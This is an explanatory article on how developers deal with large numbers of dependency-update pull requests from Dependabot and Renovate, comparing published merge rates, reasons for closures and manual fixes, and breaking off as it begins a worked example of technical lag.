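# How Developers Handle High Volumes of Pull Requests from Dependabot and Renovate

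## What do Dependabot and Renovate send to developers?

Dependabot and Renovate are programs that check for new releases of the outside libraries and tools a software project uses. When they find one, they propose a change that moves the project to the newer version. Dependabot belongs to GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing source code. Renovate is an open-source project owned by the software-security company Mend. Developers call such programs dependency bots. On an active project, a bot can propose several hundred changes within about two years.

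The bots automate dependency updates, which developers tend to put off. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) puts the number of outside components in a typical project at tens to thousands. It cites an earlier study of 4,600 Java projects, 81.5% of which still used outdated versions because developers did not know about the new releases or did not want the extra work. In a 2019 survey cited in GitHub's *Keep all your packages up to date with Dependabot* (2020), 52% of developers described updating as painful. Delay matters most when an old version has a known vulnerability. GitHub's *Introducing new ways to keep your code secure* (2019) gives an industry estimate that more than 70% of such vulnerabilities remain unpatched after 30 days.

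### Manifests, lockfiles and version numbers

A dependency is a library, package, framework or development tool that a project uses and other people maintain. The project lists its dependencies in a manifest, a short text file that names each one and the version required, such as package.json in JavaScript projects or pom.xml in Java projects that use the build tool Maven. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, reads the manifest and downloads the packages from a public registry, so the project does not normally contain their code.

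A manifest entry can allow a range of versions. If it reads 1.0.x, npm may install version 1.0.9 once it reaches the registry, so two developers who install the same project a week apart may get different code. Many projects therefore also keep a lockfile, where the package manager records the exact version of every package it installed, including the dependencies' own dependencies.

Most version numbers follow semantic versioning, the MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH convention that Microsoft's *Dependabot security updates* explains to new users of the bot. A patch release, such as 2.3.5 after 2.3.4, should only fix bugs. A minor release, such as 2.4.0, should add features without breaking existing ones. Only a major release, such as 3.0.0, should break code that uses the package. Nobody enforces these rules, and the people who publish a package and choose its version number can misjudge how a change will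 affect others.

On GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub displays it as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. Someone with authority over the project then merges (accepts) or closes (rejects) it. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds the project with the proposed change, runs the project's tests and reports a pass or failure beside the pull request.

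### One update, step by step

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (2017), Mirhosseini and Parnin explained the procedure through an invented maintainer, Vera. Her library has over 50 dependencies, and she has time to work on it once a month. Suppose her manifest lists one dependency at version 2.3.4, and the dependency's developers now publish 2.3.5.

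The bot first has to find the release. Dependabot checks for new versions on a schedule set in the project's configuration file, dependabot.yml, and compares them with the manifest. By default, it now skips versions less than three days old to allow time for faults to be found, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*. The bot then changes 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 in the manifest. If the project has a lockfile, that must change too, and Renovate makes both edits in the same commit (a saved set of changes).

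Next the bot opens a pull request with a title such as "Bump node-forge from 1.4.0 to 1.4.3". The description contains the release notes and changelog that the package's developers wrote. Dependabot may add a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs in other projects that passed after the same update. According to *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024), each new pull request starts the receiving project's CI, and Dependabot adds the result to the data used to calculate the score.

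Vera now has a pull request marked with a pass or a failure. GitHub advises developers to check that the tests pass, read the changelog and release notes, and then merge. She can also close the request or do nothing. If version 2.3.6 appears while the request is still open, or if she updates the package by hand, Dependabot closes the obsolete request itself. A request replaced by a newer one is called superseded, and counts of closed requests include these as well as the ones developers rejected.

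### The code that the diff does not show

A pull request from Dependabot or Renovate refers to code changes made in another project's repository (its store of files and their history), whereas a colleague's pull request contains the changes themselves. An update from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 changes one digit in the manifest, plus a few lines of version numbers, download addresses and checksums in the lockfile. The package's developers may have fixed one typo between the two releases or rewritten half the package, and the reviewer would see the same digit change in either case.

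Mirhosseini and Parnin give an example of a small version change that could break a project. Between versions 2.0.x and 2.1.x of the mongodb driver, which connects JavaScript programs to a database, the sort function stopped accepting a list of objects and required a list of lists. By the convention, this was a minor release and should have been safe. A bot's pull request would have shown a small change in a version number, but developers would have had to rewrite every sorted query that used the old form. CI could have caught the problem only if the project's tests ran such a query.

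The diff includes a dependency's changed files only when Dependabot updates a vendored copy, which it can do for certain package managers. A vendored copy is dependency code that a project keeps in its own repository so that it can build even when the package servers are down. Everyone else has to compare the two releases in the package's repository to see the changed code. A developer who doesn't do that has only indirect evidence: the version number, the maintainers' description of the release, and the test results.

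### Version updates and security updates

Dependabot opens two kinds of pull request, which look similar. Version updates move a dependency to its latest release, whether or not anything was wrong with the old one, and a project receives them only after someone adds a dependabot.yml file. Security updates fix published vulnerabilities. GitHub monitors the US National Vulnerability Database and other sources and alerts projects that use an affected version. If a project has enabled security updates, Dependabot also opens a pull request to fix the vulnerability.

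Security updates and version updates also propose different versions. According to GitHub's *Dependabot security updates*, a security update moves to the minimum version that includes the patch. If version 2.3.4 has a vulnerability that 2.3.5 fixes, and the newest release is 3.1.0, the security update proposes 2.3.5 and the version update proposes 3.1.0. The smaller change brings in less unfamiliar code and should break less. Security updates also bypass the project's schedule and the three-day wait.

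He and colleagues classed only 6.9% of the Dependabot pull requests in their sample as security updates. This figure is an estimate. By default, GitHub shows the security banner only to a repository's administrators, so they had to match each request against GitHub's public list of vulnerabilities. Even so, results for security updates are a poor guide to how developers treat the rest, which are not urgent.

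### From Greenkeeper to GitHub's own bot

The practice of sending dependency updates as pull requests goes back to Greenkeeper, which Stephan Bönnemann and Christoph Witzko presented at a JavaScript conference in 2015, according to Greenkeeper's own history. Other services already helped developers track dependencies, but Neighbourhoodie (2020), the Berlin company that ran Greenkeeper, claims to have been the first to build such a service around pull requests, so that updates arrived where developers already reviewed each other's work.

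Two competitors followed in 2017. Renovate was first released in January, and Dependabot's first merged request dates from April. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* reports that developers had merged a million Dependabot requests by July 2019. GitHub had acquired Dependabot that May. In November, WhiteSource (now Mend) acquired Renovate and made its paid versions free, as it announced in *Renovate, an Open Source Project for Software Dependency Updates* (2019). Neighbourhoodie pointed to both deals when it closed Greenkeeper on 3 June 2020 and invited its users to move to the security company Snyk.

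GitHub turned Dependabot from an optional service into part of its platform. Companies had paid $15 to $100 a month for it, but GitHub made it free for every repository and had enabled security updates on most of them by mid-2020. Users merged more than 776,000 of those updates between November 2019 and June 2020. GitHub then built version updates into the site as a public beta and announced their general release in *Dependabot version updates are now generally available!* (2021). The older Dependabot Preview shut down in August 2021. These dates matter when reading the research because the 2017 results concern Greenkeeper, and He and colleagues studied only the version of Dependabot built into GitHub.

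Renovate remained popular with people who manage many repositories. Tanna (2024), in *Why I recommend Renovate over any other dependency update tools*, recalls introducing Dependabot at Deliveroo, where one team owned about 30 repositories and had to write a dependabot.yml by hand for each. A week later the team wanted less noise and had to change the files one repository at a time. Renovate detects a project's package files without needing them listed, can open an "onboarding" pull request with a suggested configuration, and lets many repositories share one set of rules. It supports over 90 package managers and also works on platforms other than GitHub, including GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps.

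### How many requests arrive

Dependabot's co-founder, Baker, quoted in SecurityWeek in 2019, expected a typical Ruby project, with 38 direct dependencies, to get two updates a week. Baker expected 94% of these to break nothing, so a developer would have to write code in response only once every two months and could otherwise "just click 'merge'".

Baker's figure of two pull requests a week is close to the median in a larger count. He et al. counted the requests that Dependabot had opened in 1,823 GitHub projects up to February 2022, and the median was 204 per project. GitHub's own bot had offered version updates for only 20 months by then, so the median project received at least two requests a week. The mean was higher, at 304, because some projects had received thousands. These figures don't describe GitHub as a whole. The sample included only projects with regular activity, at least ten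 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least ten merged Dependabot requests, so it leaves out projects that tried the bot and ignored it from the start.

JavaScript accounts for much of the load. Projects that use npm made up 44.1% of the sample, but 64.9% of the requests were for npm packages, and one developer in the accompanying survey called JavaScript much noisier than Ruby. The most frequent subject was @types/node, with 29,352 requests. It is a set of descriptions that lets a compiler check code written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and none of it runs in the finished product. The next four were eslint (13,193 requests), @typescript-eslint/parser (11,833), @typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin (10,917) and webpack (9,484), which developers use mainly while writing or packaging code. He and colleagues took this as an early sign of noise, since it is disputed whether such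 tools need constant updating.

Updates to a small set of dependencies can make up a sizable share of a project's commits. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* examines GCToolkit, a Java library from Microsoft. As of July 2026, 92 of the project's 578 commits were Dependabot version bumps, about one in six, and 61 of the 92 dated from the previous twelve months. The project had configured version updates only for GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps used in automated workflows, and not yet for the Java packages the library uses. Dependabot checked for updates every weekday and, without a grouping rule, opened a separate pull request for each dependency, so ten available updates meant ten pull requests, ten CI runs and ten notifications.

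Renovate's own developers receive more pull requests from their bot than from people. Tanna, who became a maintainer in late 2025, reports in *The first 100 days as a Renovate maintainer* (2026) that the bot made 735 contributions in the first 100 days and human contributors made 314. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / renovatebot / renovate issue stats* shows that bots opened 1,829 of the repository's 3,322 pull requests in the year to mid-2025. The project has three maintainers, none of them full-time, and Tanna admits that, ironically, they have no time to review Renovate's requests themselves.

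The same team also published 419 releases in those 100 days, each of which could prompt a bot to open a request in any project that depends on Renovate. The npm registry once rejected a new release because the package already had 10,451 versions and the list of them exceeded the 100-megabyte limit. The number of requests a project receives depends on how often other people publish releases, and they have been publishing more often as they automate the process.

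The best running count of Dependabot pull requests across GitHub is the Ecosyste.ms index described in *About Dependabot Tracker*. It uses GitHub's public event stream, so it leaves out private repositories. The index listed 7.7 million requests in 1.07 million repositories early in 2026, and 10.66 million in 1.5 million repositories by November. The November list also shows how one release spreads, with three unrelated projects receiving the same security update, node-forge 1.4.0 to 1.4.3, within a couple of hours. Version updates still have room to grow. According to GitHub figures relayed in Panto's *GitHub Statistics*, 2.67 million projects had Dependabot in their settings, while 846,000 repositories had a dependabot.yml file, 137% more than a year earlier. Renovate is harder to count because it runs on many platforms and often on a company's own servers, where its requests leave no public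 record.

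## What share of bot pull requests is merged?

Published merge rates for Dependabot range from 25% to 76%. Both figures are for security updates, so the urgency of the request cannot explain the difference. Most of it comes from which projects were studied and which pull requests were counted in the total.

### The published rates

Mirhosseini and Parnin found in 2017 that developers merged about a third of the pull requests from Greenkeeper, a result that later authors often quote. The rate was 32% for requests that Travis CI had built and tested. For requests without a build, the paper gives 26% in one place and 27% in another. Mirhosseini and Parnin did not restrict the sample to popular, busy projects, because many libraries are in use but rarely worked on.

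The later studies in the table below looked at Dependabot, and three of them covered only security updates. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021) studied mainly the older Dependabot Preview in JavaScript projects from June 2017 to April 2020. In *Securing Dependencies*, Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues (2025) also studied JavaScript projects, but over the year to May 2020, when GitHub's built-in bot sent only security updates. In *Dependabot and security pull requests*, Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha (2024) searched GitHub for every Dependabot pull request labelled "security" up to September 2023, in any language.

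The other two studies included version updates. Estevão, Lott and colleagues (2025), in *Gerenciamento Automatizado de Dependências*, examined the 500 most-starred GitHub projects and counted all Dependabot requests together. In the other study, He and colleagues separated version updates from security updates. They also split the security updates by whether the project had a dependabot.yml file when the request arrived, which meant it used version updates too.

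| Study | Bot and type of update | Projects | Requests counted | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017 | Greenkeeper, all updates | 2,578 JavaScript projects with a star and at least 20 commits | All, including open | 32% with CI, 26% or 27% without |
| Alfadel and colleagues, 2021 | Dependabot, security | 2,904 JavaScript projects with a star and more than 20 commits | 13,003 merged or closed | 65.42% |
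| He and colleagues, 2022 | Dependabot, version | 1,823 active projects with at least 10 merged Dependabot requests | 502,752 | 70.13% |
| He and colleagues, 2022 | Dependabot, security, with dependabot.yml | Same projects | 13,406 | 73.71% |
| He and colleagues, 2022 | Dependabot, security, without dependabot.yml | Same projects | 23,907 | 76.01% |
| Rebatchi and colleagues, 2024 | Dependabot, security | 47,154 repositories, mostly with few stars | 401,236, including open | 25% |
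| Mohayeji and colleagues, 2025 | Dependabot, security | 978 JavaScript projects with commits every month | 4,195 merged or closed | 57% |
| Estevão and colleagues, 2025 | Dependabot, all updates | 232 of the 500 most-starred projects | 40,292, including open | 59.5% |

The bot, the projects and the method of counting all changed between the two studies, so the rise from 32% in 2017 to 70% five years later can't be taken as evidence of growing trust in the bots. The lowest Dependabot figure also comes from some of the more recent data.

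The comparison between version updates and security updates is more reliable because He and colleagues made it within one set of projects. Developers in those projects merged security updates only four to six percentage points more often than version updates. Merge rates for security updates differ by about 50 percentage points between studies.

### One set of requests, several merge rates

The merged share depends on whether open pull requests are counted. Alfadel and colleagues collected 15,243 pull requests for security updates and excluded the 2,240 that were still open, because developers had not yet decided what to do with them. Developers had merged 8,506 of the remaining 13,003, which gives the published 65%. Including the open requests would lower the share to 56%.

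The merge rate falls to 56% if open requests are included. Excluding both open and superseded requests raises it to about 79%, or 8,506 of roughly 10,720. Superseded requests made up 50.8% of the 4,497 that closed without a merge, or about 2,280.

There is a good case for leaving superseded requests out of the merge rate. Suppose one of Vera's dependencies publishes a release every week, and she merges updates once a month. The bot opens four requests, closes the first three as it replaces them, and she merges the fourth. Her merge rate is 25%, although she accepted the newest version every time she looked. Greenkeeper users described a faster version of this to Mirhosseini and Parnin. Package developers would publish several releases in a row while correcting small mistakes, and every downstream project could get three to five requests at once. One such release of a package called `request`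 only removed a trailing comma.

Leaving open requests out of the total is harder to defend. Half of the merges in Alfadel and colleagues' data happened within about a day, so a request that has been open for a year has probably been ignored. If it is left out, a project that ignored it looks the same as one that never received it. Leaving out a request that arrived yesterday is fairer, because it may well be merged tomorrow.

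This matters most for the 25% merge rate that Rebatchi and colleagues reported. Of their 401,236 security updates, developers or the bot's auto-merge function had merged 101,616. Another 176,895 were closed without being merged, and 122,725 were still open. Excluding the open requests raises the merge rate to 36%. Rebatchi and colleagues also reported that 86% of closed requests were superseded, but it is unclear whether they mean all closed requests or only those that Dependabot closed. Also excluding the superseded requests raises the merge rate to 80% on the first reading and 73% on the second.

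The same calculation gave 79% for Alfadel and colleagues' projects. The published rates of 25% and 65% are therefore poor measures of how often developers turn down an update they have considered. The rates differ mainly because developers in the larger sample more often left requests open, indefinitely or until a newer one replaced them. When Rebatchi and colleagues asked developers why they did not deal with security requests, most of the 18 who replied said the updates were a low priority, and others said they lacked the time.

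Open requests hardly affect the merge rates in the remaining Dependabot-only samples where they were counted. They made up 5% of the security updates that Mohayeji and colleagues collected, and including them would lower the merge rate from 57% to 54%. In Estevão and colleagues' data, they made up 2% of requests and are already included in the 59.5% merge rate.

### Why requests close without a merge

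Estevão and colleagues label all 15,512 closed requests in their sample "rejected", which probably overstates the number of refusals, since Dependabot closes obsolete requests itself. Alfadel and colleagues read the comments to find out why requests were closed. They set aside the 57 closed requests without comments, and one researcher sorted the other 4,440 by reason. A second researcher independently sorted a sample of 354, and the two agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.96).

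| Reason for closing without a merge | Share | Closed by |
|---|---|---|
| A newer request superseded it | 50.8% | Dependabot, except for 1.06% closed by developers |
| Developers had already updated the dependency by hand | 30.1% | Dependabot |
| The project no longer used the dependency | 6.6% | Dependabot |
| Another package's version requirements blocked the update | 6.4% | Dependabot |
| Tests failed | 3.2% | Developers |
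| Dependabot had prepared the update incorrectly | 1.4% | Dependabot |
| The request did not meet the project's rules for contributions | 1.1% | Developers |
| Unknown | 0.4% | Developers |

Developers closed only about 6% of these requests, or roughly 260. Some of those closures were not refusals, since a few maintainers closed several requests to combine the changes into one. Counting only the 260 closures and the 8,506 merges would give a merge rate of 97%.

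Other studies also found that the bot does most of the closing. Rebatchi and colleagues attribute 92% of the closures of security updates to Dependabot and 8% to developers, who mainly objected to breaking changes, failed tests or effects on core components. He and colleagues checked ten closed requests that someone had acted on, for example by assigning a reviewer. Dependabot had closed nine because a newer release or a manual update had made them obsolete.

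Some of the smaller categories are problems with the bot or with paperwork. Version requirements can block an update when two packages must be updated together. Version 16.1.0 of eslint-config-airbnb, a set of rules for the code-checking tool eslint, works only with certain versions of eslint. Dependabot would open a request to update one package and then close it because the other blocked the update. In one case of incorrect preparation, a request's title listed version 4.1.3 of the package cryptiles, but the diff updated it only to 3.1.3.

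The contribution rules were usually legal ones. Some projects require every contributor to sign a licence agreement, which a bot cannot do. Alfadel and colleagues looked at 15 requests with this problem at box-ui-elements, a project of the file-storage company Box. The maintainers closed the requests but made at least eight of the updates themselves. Manual updates also account for 30.1% of all closures, so a merge rate understates how many updates reach the project.

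The table records the event that closed each request, which may differ from the reason nobody merged it earlier. Half of the unmerged requests had been open for eight days or more. If the next release arrived before the maintainer acted, the request would be listed as "superseded" whether the maintainer distrusted the update or was on holiday.

The 3.2% figure for failed tests is probably too low for the same reason. It counts only requests that a developer closed after a failure. If the tests failed and nobody responded, Dependabot would eventually close the request as superseded or already updated. Mirhosseini and Parnin checked the builds directly and found that 24% of Greenkeeper's requests failed. They studied a different bot and all kinds of updates, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to treat 3.2% as the rate at which updates break a build.

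### How the choice of projects changes the rate

He and colleagues included only projects with at least ten merged Dependabot requests, a number they say they chose by intuition. They therefore selected projects partly by the outcome that the merge rate measures. For example, their rule excludes a project that merged nine of 300 requests but includes one that merged ten of 12.

The 70% is therefore a fair estimate for active projects that have adopted Dependabot, but too high for all projects that receive its pull requests. He et al. noticed this problem when they compared their merge rate for security updates with the 65.42% from the earlier study. They wrote that the difference might come from developers becoming more welcoming or from their selection of projects.

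Rebatchi and colleagues had the opposite kind of sample. Half of the repositories their search returned had at most one star, and the typical repository had seen no activity for about six months. GitHub had turned on security updates for most repositories by mid-2020, so many owners may never have asked for the bot. The 25% merge rate therefore partly reflects how many repositories are no longer maintained.

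Project activity does not fully explain the differences in merge rates, though. Mohayeji and colleagues only included projects with at least 100 commits at the start of the study period and at least one commit in every month of it. They used a classification tool to remove repositories used for coursework, experiments or file storage, and dropped 390 projects that used more than one dependency bot. Alfadel and colleagues had much looser selection rules, yet found a merge rate eight percentage points higher.

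This is more surprising given how the two versions of Dependabot worked. Dependabot Preview always proposed the latest secure version and often replaced its own request when another release appeared. The built-in bot proposes the lowest version that fixes the vulnerability, so a new release is less likely to make it replace a request. That difference should have raised the merge rate in Mohayeji and colleagues' study.

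One possible explanation is that users had chosen to install Dependabot Preview, and some let it merge pull requests automatically, whereas GitHub introduced the built-in service without asking each project. Mohayeji and colleagues list this lack of notice among the things that put maintainers off. Neither study tests whether this explains the eight-point difference.

Merge rates also vary widely between projects. In Estevão and colleagues' sample, projects merged between 22% and 100% of their Dependabot requests, with a median of 58.43%. Microsoft's autogen merged all of its requests. Nest, a framework for building server software in JavaScript, received 3,321 requests, more than any other project, and merged 69%. Those requests were 8% of the study's total, so Nest affects the overall merge rate of 59.5% far more than a typical project, which received 43 requests.

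The differences are wider still in the data from Mohayeji and colleagues. At least a quarter of their projects merged no security updates, and at least a quarter merged every one. Some of this variation arises because the median project received only three updates, and a project that receives one can only merge 0% or 100%. But projects that received 11 or more still varied widely, with a quarter merging 26% or less and another quarter merging 94% or more.

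Mohayeji and colleagues found few project characteristics that predict which group a project falls into. Projects with more stars merged a slightly larger share (a correlation of 0.16), and a project's size, age and number of commits made no significant difference. Projects with both tests and active CI merged 58% on average, against 55% for those with neither. Mirhosseini and Parnin had found a similarly small gap between requests with and without a CI build.

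### Bot requests compared with human ones

In the largest comparison between bots and people, b pull requests were merged about half as often as human ones. Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021), in *Bots Don’t Mind Waiting, Do They?*, examined 20.6 million GitHub pull requests opened between January 2019 and May 2020. People had opened 13.77 million, of which 72.53% were merged, and bots had opened 6.85 million, of which 37.38% were merged. Both totals include requests that were still open.

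Wyrich and colleagues became interested in the question after running a bot for 41 days that proposed small code improvements to a team of students. The students thought it was useful, but few felt responsible for it, and some of its requests stayed open for a week or more. Students who wanted a review could keep asking the others until someone agreed, but the bot had no way to follow up on its requests.

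The GitHub data fit that explanation. On average, people took 12.3 hours to respond to a bot's request and 13 minutes to a person's. They commented on 2.22% of bot requests and 23.36% of human ones. The bots' requests were much smaller, adding an average of 673 lines compared with 4,280 for human requests, so size doesn't explain the delay.

Wyrich and colleagues warn against treating the difference in merge rates as a measure of prejudice against bots. Most of the bot requests updated dependencies, while people proposed every kind of change. Eight dependency bots, led by Dependabot, opened at least three quarters of the bot requests. Their requests may have been less urgent than people's. Dependabot also closes its own requests when they become obsolete, which lowers the bots' merge rate, and people have no real equivalent to this practice.

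The human figure is also an odd benchmark. Human requests took an average of 14 minutes to be merged, which is very little time to review thousands of lines. Many were probably merged by their own authors or by a colleague who already knew what was in them.

Pull requests in which people address vulnerable dependencies offer a closer comparison, because they deal with the same problem as Dependabot's. Rebatchi and colleagues collected 115,299 of them, of which 74% were merged, 15% were closed and 11% were still open. The gap between that 74% and Dependabot's 25% is even wider than the one Wyrich and colleagues found.

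The gap between human and Dependabot merge rates narrows sharply once the totals are comparable. The human merge rate is 83% when open requests are excluded, and Dependabot's is between 73% and 80% when open and superseded requests are excluded. People also tend to open a request only after deciding that the update is worth making, whereas Dependabot opens one whenever an update matches its rules, so we would expect a small gap even if maintainers treated both alike.

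These adjusted figures cover only requests that somebody dealt with. Maintainers left 31% of Dependabot's security requests open, compared with 11% of human pull requests. Most of the bots' disadvantage seems to come from requests that stay open without anyone judging the update.

### Renovate and private companies

There is little evidence on Renovate. The largest figure comes from Rebatchi and colleagues, who found that 56% of 320,634 Renovate requests were merged, 26% were closed and 18% were open. The merge rate was more than twice Dependabot's in the same study. Greenkeeper's rate was 28%, close to what Mirhosseini and Parnin had found, and Depfu's was 22%. Only 6% of requests from Snyk's bot were merged, and 85% were still open.

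This ranking is a weak basis for choosing a bot. Rebatchi and colleagues identified Dependabot's security updates by their label, but for the other bots they searched for requests that mentioned the words "dependency", "security" and "vulnerability" anywhere in the title, description or comments. Renovate copies release notes into its descriptions, so the search could have picked up ordinary version updates whose notes contained those words.

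When a newer version appears, Renovate normally updates its open pull request, while Dependabot closes the old one and opens another. Three releases in a month could therefore produce one merged Renovate request, or one merged and two superseded Dependabot requests, even though the maintainer made the same decision.

Renovate and Dependabot also have different owners behind their repositories, since someone has to set up Renovate, while GitHub sends Dependabot's security updates to many repositories by default. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (Erlenhov et al., 2022) compared five dependency bots across 93 projects and found that projects merged similar proportions of each bot's pull requests. Developers had tried more than one bot in 77% of the projects. The comparison suggests that differences between projects and in how researchers count explain more of the ranking than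 differences between the bots.

Researchers have published very little about merge rates inside private companies, and all the studies in the first table used public GitHub projects. LinearB's *Bot Automation Report* does show that companies receive many of these requests. LinearB, which sells software for tracking the work of development teams, found that bots opened 13.3% of pull requests at organisations that use tools such as Dependabot and Renovate. LinearB says its data cover more than 2,800 teams and 3 million requests. Bots opened a third of the pull requests in the public data that Wyrich and colleagues studied.

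Company teams may well handle the requests differently. An employer can assign someone to dependency updates, which few volunteer projects can do, and can require approvals that slow every merge. Without published merge rates, it is unclear whether companies accept a larger or smaller share of their bots' requests.

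## Do updates still get made when the pull request is not merged?

Developers can ignore a bot's pull request and still adopt the new version, for example by editing the manifest by hand or updating everything at once a month later. They may also stop using the package, which makes the update unnecessary. None of these changes counts as a merge, so researchers have had to examine the history of the project's files to find out how often they happen.

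### Merged within hours or left open

Developers who merge a bot's request usually do it quickly. In the projects that He and colleagues studied, half of the merged version updates were merged within 0.18 days, or about four hours, while requests closed without a merge had stayed open for a median of three days. Alfadel and colleagues found the same pattern for security updates and concluded that developers either merge a request quickly or leave it open for a long time. Rebatchi and colleagues found an even wider gap in their much larger and less active sample.

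| Study | Type of update | Median days to merge | Median days to close without a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Version | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| He and colleagues | Security, with dependabot.yml | 0.18 | 5.00 |
| He and colleagues | Security, without dependabot.yml | 0.76 | 5.71 |
| Alfadel and colleagues | Security | 1 | 8 |
| Rebatchi and colleagues | Security | 1 | 24 if the bot closed it, 36 if a developer did |

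Since Dependabot does most of the closing, the closing times mainly show how soon a request became obsolete. People had often looked at the request well before it was closed. He et al. found human activity on 72% of requests, usually within a day. In their survey of 131 developers, 85% agreed that they respond fast when they can merge a request safely, and 63% that they otherwise ignore it or respond more slowly.

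Some merges also took much longer than the medians. In Alfadel and colleagues' data, a third took more than a day and a quarter took more than four. The researchers built a statistical model to predict which merges would happen within four days, using 13 characteristics of the request, the project and the vulnerability. These explained 22% of the variation. Giving each project its own baseline raised that to 67%, so much depends on habits that the researchers could not measure directly.

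Two recent studies of scientific software compared merge times for pull requests from bots and people. In Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, the median was 0.33 days for Dependabot's requests and 0.29 days for human ones (*Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, 2026). In nf-core, a community that maintains shared analysis pipelines, it was 0.43 days for Renovate, 0.54 for Dependabot and 0.39 for people (*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*, 2026). These medians exclude requests that were never merged. Galaxy's developers merged 69% of Dependabot's requests and 89% of human ones, a much wider gap than the one in merge times.

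### Following each vulnerability to its fix

Mohayeji and colleagues, who found that 57% of security updates were merged, also examined what happened to the vulnerabilities behind the requests. They used a program to read the dependency files in each request's parent commit, the saved state of the project on which Dependabot had built its change. The program compared the versions in those files with 1,063 entries from GitHub's list of vulnerabilities. The 4,195 requests covered 4,978 vulnerabilities, because one request can fix several.

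The program then followed the project's later commits, branch by branch, until the vulnerable version was gone. The researchers defined the fix as the earliest commit that removed this version and eventually reached the project's main branch. Because branches split and rejoin, the program often returned several candidates, and a person had to choose between them. A second person repeated 50 of these choices and agreed every time. The researchers credited the fix to Dependabot if it had written the commit, and otherwise to a developer.

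While testing the program, they found a fault in Dependabot. In 133 cases, developers had merged the security update, but yarn.lock, the lockfile of the JavaScript package manager Yarn, still listed the vulnerable version. The bot had corrected only some of the file's entries for the package. So a merged request doesn't guarantee that the project has stopped using the old version.

Dependabot's commits fixed 2,662 of the vulnerabilities (53%), developers fixed 1,507 by hand (30%), and 809 (16%) remained. Developers therefore fixed about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that Dependabot's commits did not. These were active projects, so the result may not hold for the many repositories that nobody maintains.

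Manual fixes here include every fix that Dependabot did not write. In about a third of them, developers removed the package instead of updating it. Others may have been accidental. When a developer updates one package, the package manager may also install newer versions of that package's dependencies, which can fix a vulnerability the developer didn't know about.

Manual fixes also took much longer. Some vulnerabilities were still there when observation ended, so averaging only the known fixing times would make developers look faster than they were. Mohayeji and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which includes the unfixed vulnerabilities as lasting at least until the final day of observation and estimates the chance that a vulnerability will last beyond any given time. Nearly a third were gone within 24 hours of the bot's request and most within two weeks, but the estimated chance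 of lasting more than a year was 18%.

Developers merged about half of the bot's fixes within a day and another quarter within eleven days. Only 18% of manual fixes were made within a day, and half took at least a month and a half. Working by hand may not have caused the delay, because developers merge the easy requests at once, and the ones left over are those they thought risky or unimportant, or never opened. Risk, as judged by version number, explains little of the difference, since 6.8% of manual fixes involved a major version change, compared with 4.7% of the bot's. Whatever the cause, projects that didn't merge the request typically kept a publicly known vulnerability for weeks longer.

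### Manual fixes that match the bot's version

Some developers may have read the bot's pull request and made the same change themselves. Mohayeji and colleagues looked for signs of this in the version numbers. Dependabot's security updates propose the lowest safe version, whereas a developer who updates a package without seeing the request would often take the newest. They therefore called a manual fix "inspired" if it used the exact version proposed in an earlier request even though a newer version was available at the time.

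They found 220 inspired fixes, which is 15% of all manual fixes, or 22% excluding fixes that removed the package. The test misses some copying because it excludes any case where the bot's version was also the newest. It also excludes any developer who learned of the problem from the pull request and then chose a later release.

Some of the 220 cases could also be coincidences. In 203 of them, the matching version was in the lockfile, where the package manager often chooses versions without the developer naming them. Only five of the 220 commit messages mentioned Dependabot or one of its requests, and 20 mentioned security. The inspired fixes took a median of 68 days, against 44 for other manual fixes, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the requests did prompt these fixes, developers typically waited about two months before acting on them.

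### Pull requests as reminders

Survey answers are clearer evidence of this practice than commit records. Several respondents to He and colleagues' survey use Dependabot only to learn that new versions exist. One waits and then updates everything "in a single shot with plain package managers". Another makes each update by hand and checks whether anything broke. A third found it faster to update from the command line and kept the bot mainly because people recommend it. One developer, who felt they were using half of the bot's capability, wanted a single panel listing the available updates instead of a pull request for each.

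This way of working suits people who already set time aside for updates. Mirhosseini and Parnin sorted developers' habits into three kinds: updating as soon as a release appears, updating on a schedule, and waiting until something forces the change. One developer on a schedule reviewed dependencies every quarter and then recommended upgrades to management. A bot's pull request could be useful to this developer in January but have no chance of being merged before March.

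Nobody has measured how common reminder-only use is. Mohayeji and colleagues checked whether developers saved up their security fixes, which would help explain why manual fixes take so long. They found two projects where people had fixed at least five vulnerabilities by hand within a month. But they counted fixes made in separate commits, so they would have missed a developer who updated everything in one commit. Most of the projects had also received only a few security updates, so developers had little to save up.

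A reminder can lead to updates without a pull request. Some JavaScript projects display a David-DM badge, an image on the project's front page that turns red when dependencies are out of date. The badge changes no files and runs no tests. Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 3,619 projects that used the badge with 2,578 that used Greenkeeper and 1,273 that used neither. Badge projects upgraded their dependencies 1.4 times as often as projects with neither, and Greenkeeper projects 1.6 times as often.

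So Greenkeeper projects upgraded more than the others even though their developers merged only about a third of the tool's pull requests. These projects also went back to an older version more often, typically after two or three days, probably because the new one had broken something. Subtracting these reversals lowers the Greenkeeper figure only slightly, to 1.5. The average time between updates was 85 days with Greenkeeper, compared with 113 with a badge and 114 with neither.

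The small gap between 1.4 and 1.6 suggests that much of the benefit could come from knowing about a release, and less from having the change ready to merge. Some of the benefit could also come from the kind of people who install these tools, since the projects chose their own. Projects without any tools had about half as many stars on average, and a maintainer who puts a public badge on the front page probably already cared about outdated packages.

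### Technical lag before and after Dependabot

A fairer test compares the same project before and after it adopts a bot. He and colleagues did this with technical lag, which measures how far a project's dependencies are behind their latest releases. For a project with n dependencies, it is:

technical lag = (1/n) × the sum over all dependencies of max(0, release date of the latest version − release date of the adopted version)

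Suppose Vera has three dependencies on 1 July:

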